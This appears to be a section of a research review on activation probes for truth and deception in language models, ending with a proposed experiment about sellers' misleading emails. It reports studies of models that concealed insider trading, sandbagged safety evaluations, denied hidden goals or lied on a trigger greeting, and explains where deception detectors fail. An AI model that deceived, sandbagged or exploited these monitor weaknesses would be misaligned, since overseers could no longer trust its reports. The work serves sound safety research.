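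Even when steering succeeds, the model might be responding to a direction that it doesn't normally use. Removing the direction tests more directly whether the model normally uses it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did this in two small Qwen2.5 models with eight directions for emotions such as joy and anger. Probes that used only these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89 and 91% accuracy. But removing the directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions, when both changed the activations by the same amount. For sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was less than a point and not statistically significant.

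The models could evidently judge sentiment nearly as well without the directions that the probes used to detect it. They may have stored the same information elsewhere in their activations, so even this test can underestimate how much a model relies on a property.

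## Whose dishonesty truth and deception probes detect

Most research on how honesty appears in activations concerns the model's own honesty. Developers want to know when a chatbot is lying to them, so researchers have trained probes to detect it. These probes may also reveal something about how models interpret other people's writing, because researchers usually train them on sentences the model didn't write.

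### Two kinds of probe

A *truth probe* separates a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. A typical training set contains thousands of short sentences about animals, cities or inventions, half of them altered to be false. If the probe classifies a chatbot's statement as false, the chatbot may have contradicted its own knowledge. Some researchers have concluded from such disagreements between probe and output that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked whether these disagreements could have other causes.

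A *deception probe* contrasts honest output with deceptive output. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Each training fact appears twice with the same wording, once after an instruction to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe therefore has to detect the effect of the instruction. It ignores the last five tokens, so it uses "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that would make the sentence true or false. The method needs little data, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) followed it closely with 306 pairs.

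Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report that it reached an AUROC above 0.96 in such tests. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses as deceptive. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, its average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. The scores ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model was told to lie, to 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

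### Reading a lie and writing one

In these training pairs, researchers supplied the sentence about the blue whale and the model only read it. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) acknowledges that its "lies" are also responses prepared in advance, which the model only read.

A transformer's activations at a given word depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same whether the model or someone else wrote the text. The model can tell its own statements from other people's only by clues in the text, such as the markers that show whose turn it is. Most of these experiments put the statement in the assistant's turn, so they test how a model represents statements attributed to itself. The probes might also work on a user's message or a pasted email. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's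 emotion in much the same way whether the speaker is a human or an assistant, and it might represent dishonesty similarly.

However, a model has less evidence about another author's lies than about its own. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call a falsehood *contextual* if the conversation reveals that the speaker knows better, and *introspective* if finding this out requires separate knowledge of the speaker's beliefs. They trained probes on about 153,000 mostly contextual examples, almost none of them written by the model being probed. They then tested two fine-tuned models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although one did have it. The denials looked alike, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

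A model reading an email can't do this, because it has no access to the sender's mind. If a liar and an honest person send the same email in the same circumstances, the model's activations will be the same. So the introspective result isn't evidence that models can detect other people's lies. The contextual training examples are more relevant, because any careful reader could notice that the speaker is contradicting their own knowledge.

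*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) compared a lying model with a model that read its lies. The liar was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that knew the user's gender and denied knowing it. One probe separated its lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.861 in the liar's own activations, but only 0.629 when the original Llama read the same transcripts. For another version, which lied whenever a certain greeting appeared, the AUROCs were 0.943 and 0.937, but the reader could have succeeded just by recognising the greeting. The first result is fragile, because some random directions reached 0.824 in the liar, and the probe failed on a similar version of Mistral.

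### Intent or instructions?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the set of facts explained only 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements.

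They also found that no single probe works well on every kind of deception. The probe with the best average in their validation tests reached a mean AUROC of 0.721 over the ten datasets. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised this to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the results. They then made new datasets for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs and forgery. For eight of the 16 kinds, the probe trained for that kind was among the three best at detecting it.

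The instructions in the training pairs state the deceptive intent outright, so a probe could learn to detect an instruction to deceive without the model inferring anything about a speaker. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found signs of a related problem using arithmetic questions in which the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested tended to rank the wrong answers as more truthful, apparently because those answers followed the instruction.

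*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous deception. Misleading emails rarely include an instruction to deceive, so spontaneous deception is the better comparison for them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it.

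Some probes also respond to any text about falsehoods. Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, tested an honesty probe on Mistral-7B. The probe fired when the model wrote fiction and when the model described a popular misconception before correcting it. Such a probe might also fire on text by an honest journalist who quotes a swindler.

### When a model plays a liar

Many tests of deception put the model in a fictional situation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model in such a test may have no deceptive intent. In one example, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a story, including the agent's posture and tone of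 voice. Like a novelist, it may have been writing a character's lie without trying to fool anyone. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test, where the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

This objection makes the tests weaker evidence about the model's own honesty but more relevant to how models represent other people. To write the scene well, Gemini has to predict what an agent with something to hide would say, so a probe that fires on the answer may be detecting the agent's dishonesty. But the agent is a character, like the butler in the detective novel, and the author is whoever wrote the prompt.

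Smith and colleagues also tested what Gemini could infer about that author by showing it prompts from the same benchmark and asking what job the sender most probably had. It often answered that the sender was an AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for system prompts from real applications. When asked, Gemini could evidently infer the purpose of the person who had invented the characters.

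Al Zami and colleagues built a probe by having models play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for the two groups. On Llama 3.3 70B, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six sets of honest and dishonest statements, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single set and tested on the others. It scored higher than those probes on Mistral and Gemma too, but lower on Qwen (0.453 against 0.559). Steering Llama along this direction made it less likely to reveal an unfavourable fact in 27 role-play scenarios.

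These results suggest that some models represent a character's dishonesty and their own in overlapping ways, but much of the overlap could come from the wording of the answers. When the lies and the honest answers all read "I do not know the answer", the role-play direction scored 0.721 on Llama, no better than the best random directions.

### The speaker's knowledge and the model's

"I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the speaker does know it. Al Zami and colleagues therefore made another direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer. It separated the identically worded lies and honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793. Relying on what the model knows makes sense when the model is the speaker, but such a probe could badly misjudge other people. It might classify a patient as lying when she truthfully says she has never heard of a drug,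 simply because the model has heard of it.

Truth probes have the same weakness. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because false claims can harm users whatever the reason. By that standard, their new probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B, even when the true and false answers followed the same character description. But a real flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is sincere, and this probe would tend to classify the statement as a lie.

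Von Klinski and colleagues also ran a test in which belief and truth conflict. The prompt says that a character, Nora, privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, and that she may or may not say so. If Nora answers 13, she is making an honest mistake. If she answers 42, she is telling the truth while believing it to be false, like the prisoner in Sartre's story. A probe for the speaker's honesty should favour 13, but the new probe and four of the earlier ones favoured the correct answers almost every time. One earlier probe always favoured the wrong answers, but it also ranked most answers backwards in the main experiment, so it probably wasn't tracking Nora's beliefs.

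*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) put the statements in the user's turn, which is closer to reading another person's message. The model played historical figures such as Darwin while it read false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that an invisible ether carries light, and false claims that he would have rejected. A truth probe scored the accepted claims as less false than the rejected ones. But training Llama 3.3 70B to play these figures moved the accepted claims only 0.05 closer to "true", on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The probe's scores mostly tracked the model's own view of the facts. The experiment varied what the reader believed rather than whether the sender was honest, so it doesn't test whether models detect lies.

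### Authors who mislead with the truth

A truth probe could work perfectly and still miss a misleading truth, such as Mary's answer about her ex-boyfriend's mononucleosis.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested whether models can deceive without lying and whether truth probes detect it. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading truth was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading truth 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B picked it 67 times. Mistral 7B picked it only 22 times, fewer than expected from random choice.

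Berger then trained truth probes on thousands of ordinary statements and had the models read all three answers to each question. In one version, Berger trained the probe on isolated statements and tested it on isolated answers. In the other, a question came before each statement in both training and testing.

| Model and version | Misleading truths flagged | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged |
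|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 54% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama, with questions | 74% | 84% | 7% |
| Gemma, statements alone | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma, with questions | 64% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral, statements alone | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral, with questions | 83% | 65% | 19% |

The probes missed about half of the misleading truths when given only the statements, but far fewer when also given the questions. Berger suggests that training on dialogue may have taught the probes to detect deceptiveness as well as falsity. The probes may instead have reacted to irrelevance, since a remark about African predators doesn't answer a question about hippos. Honest but irrelevant answers would have been a useful control. The Mistral figures are less reliable because its probes classified only 61 to 66% of ordinary statements correctly.

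Berger proposes probing for what the model thinks the listener will believe. A response would count as deceptive if the model represents it as giving the listener a false belief. Models seem to represent other people's beliefs, at least those of characters in stories, and these representations appear more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. But an honest mistake also gives the listener a false belief, so to recognise deception by another author, a model would need to estimate what that author knows and wants the reader to believe.

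### Crossing honesty with truth

There appears to be no published test of whether truth or deception probes respond when a model reads a lie written by someone else. Such a test would need to vary the author's honesty separately from the truth of the statement.

Suppose a buyer emails a seller to ask whether a blender leaks. The model reads the seller's earlier messages, which show what the seller knows, and then the seller's reply. A probe could respond to any of four properties of that reply.

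| What the seller knows and writes | Is the statement false? | Does the seller disbelieve it? | Will the buyer be misled? | Does the seller intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that it doesn't leak, writes "It doesn't leak" | No | No | No | No |
| Hasn't seen the complaints about leaks, writes "It doesn't leak" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Has read the complaints, writes "It doesn't leak" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
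| Has read the complaints, writes "It passed inspection", which is true | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongly thinks that it leaks, writes "It doesn't leak" | No | Yes | No | Yes |

An experiment with only accurate answers and ordinary lies can't separate these properties, because all four columns agree in those two cases. If the experiment also included honest mistakes and misleading truths, with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, a perfect detector of false statements would be right about the seller's intent half the time, the same as guessing. A perfect detector of whether the buyer will be misled would be right about intent three times in four.

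Four of the five cases use the same reply, so a probe can't tell them apart by its wording. The reply about the inspection needs a counterpart from a seller who knows of no leaks. The earlier messages must differ because they contain the evidence, so the researchers should train the probe on some kinds of evidence, such as customer complaints, and test it on others, such as laboratory reports. They should also check how well a classifier that only counts words does on the same messages.

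The emails should appear in the user's turn or in a document, not in the assistant's turn. Ideally, the seller's own messages would reveal what the seller knew, because a narrator's account would make the seller a character in someone else's text. Invented emails don't fully avoid this problem, since a researcher wrote them and the model may recognise that, as Gemini did with the benchmark prompts. Real correspondence released in lawsuits would be more convincing, but it is harder to establish what the writers knew.

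If a probe passed this test, the researchers could steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether it accepts the seller's next claim as true. If the direction represents the seller's intent to mislead, steering should make the model less likely to accept that seller's claims, but not those of a different seller in the same conversation.
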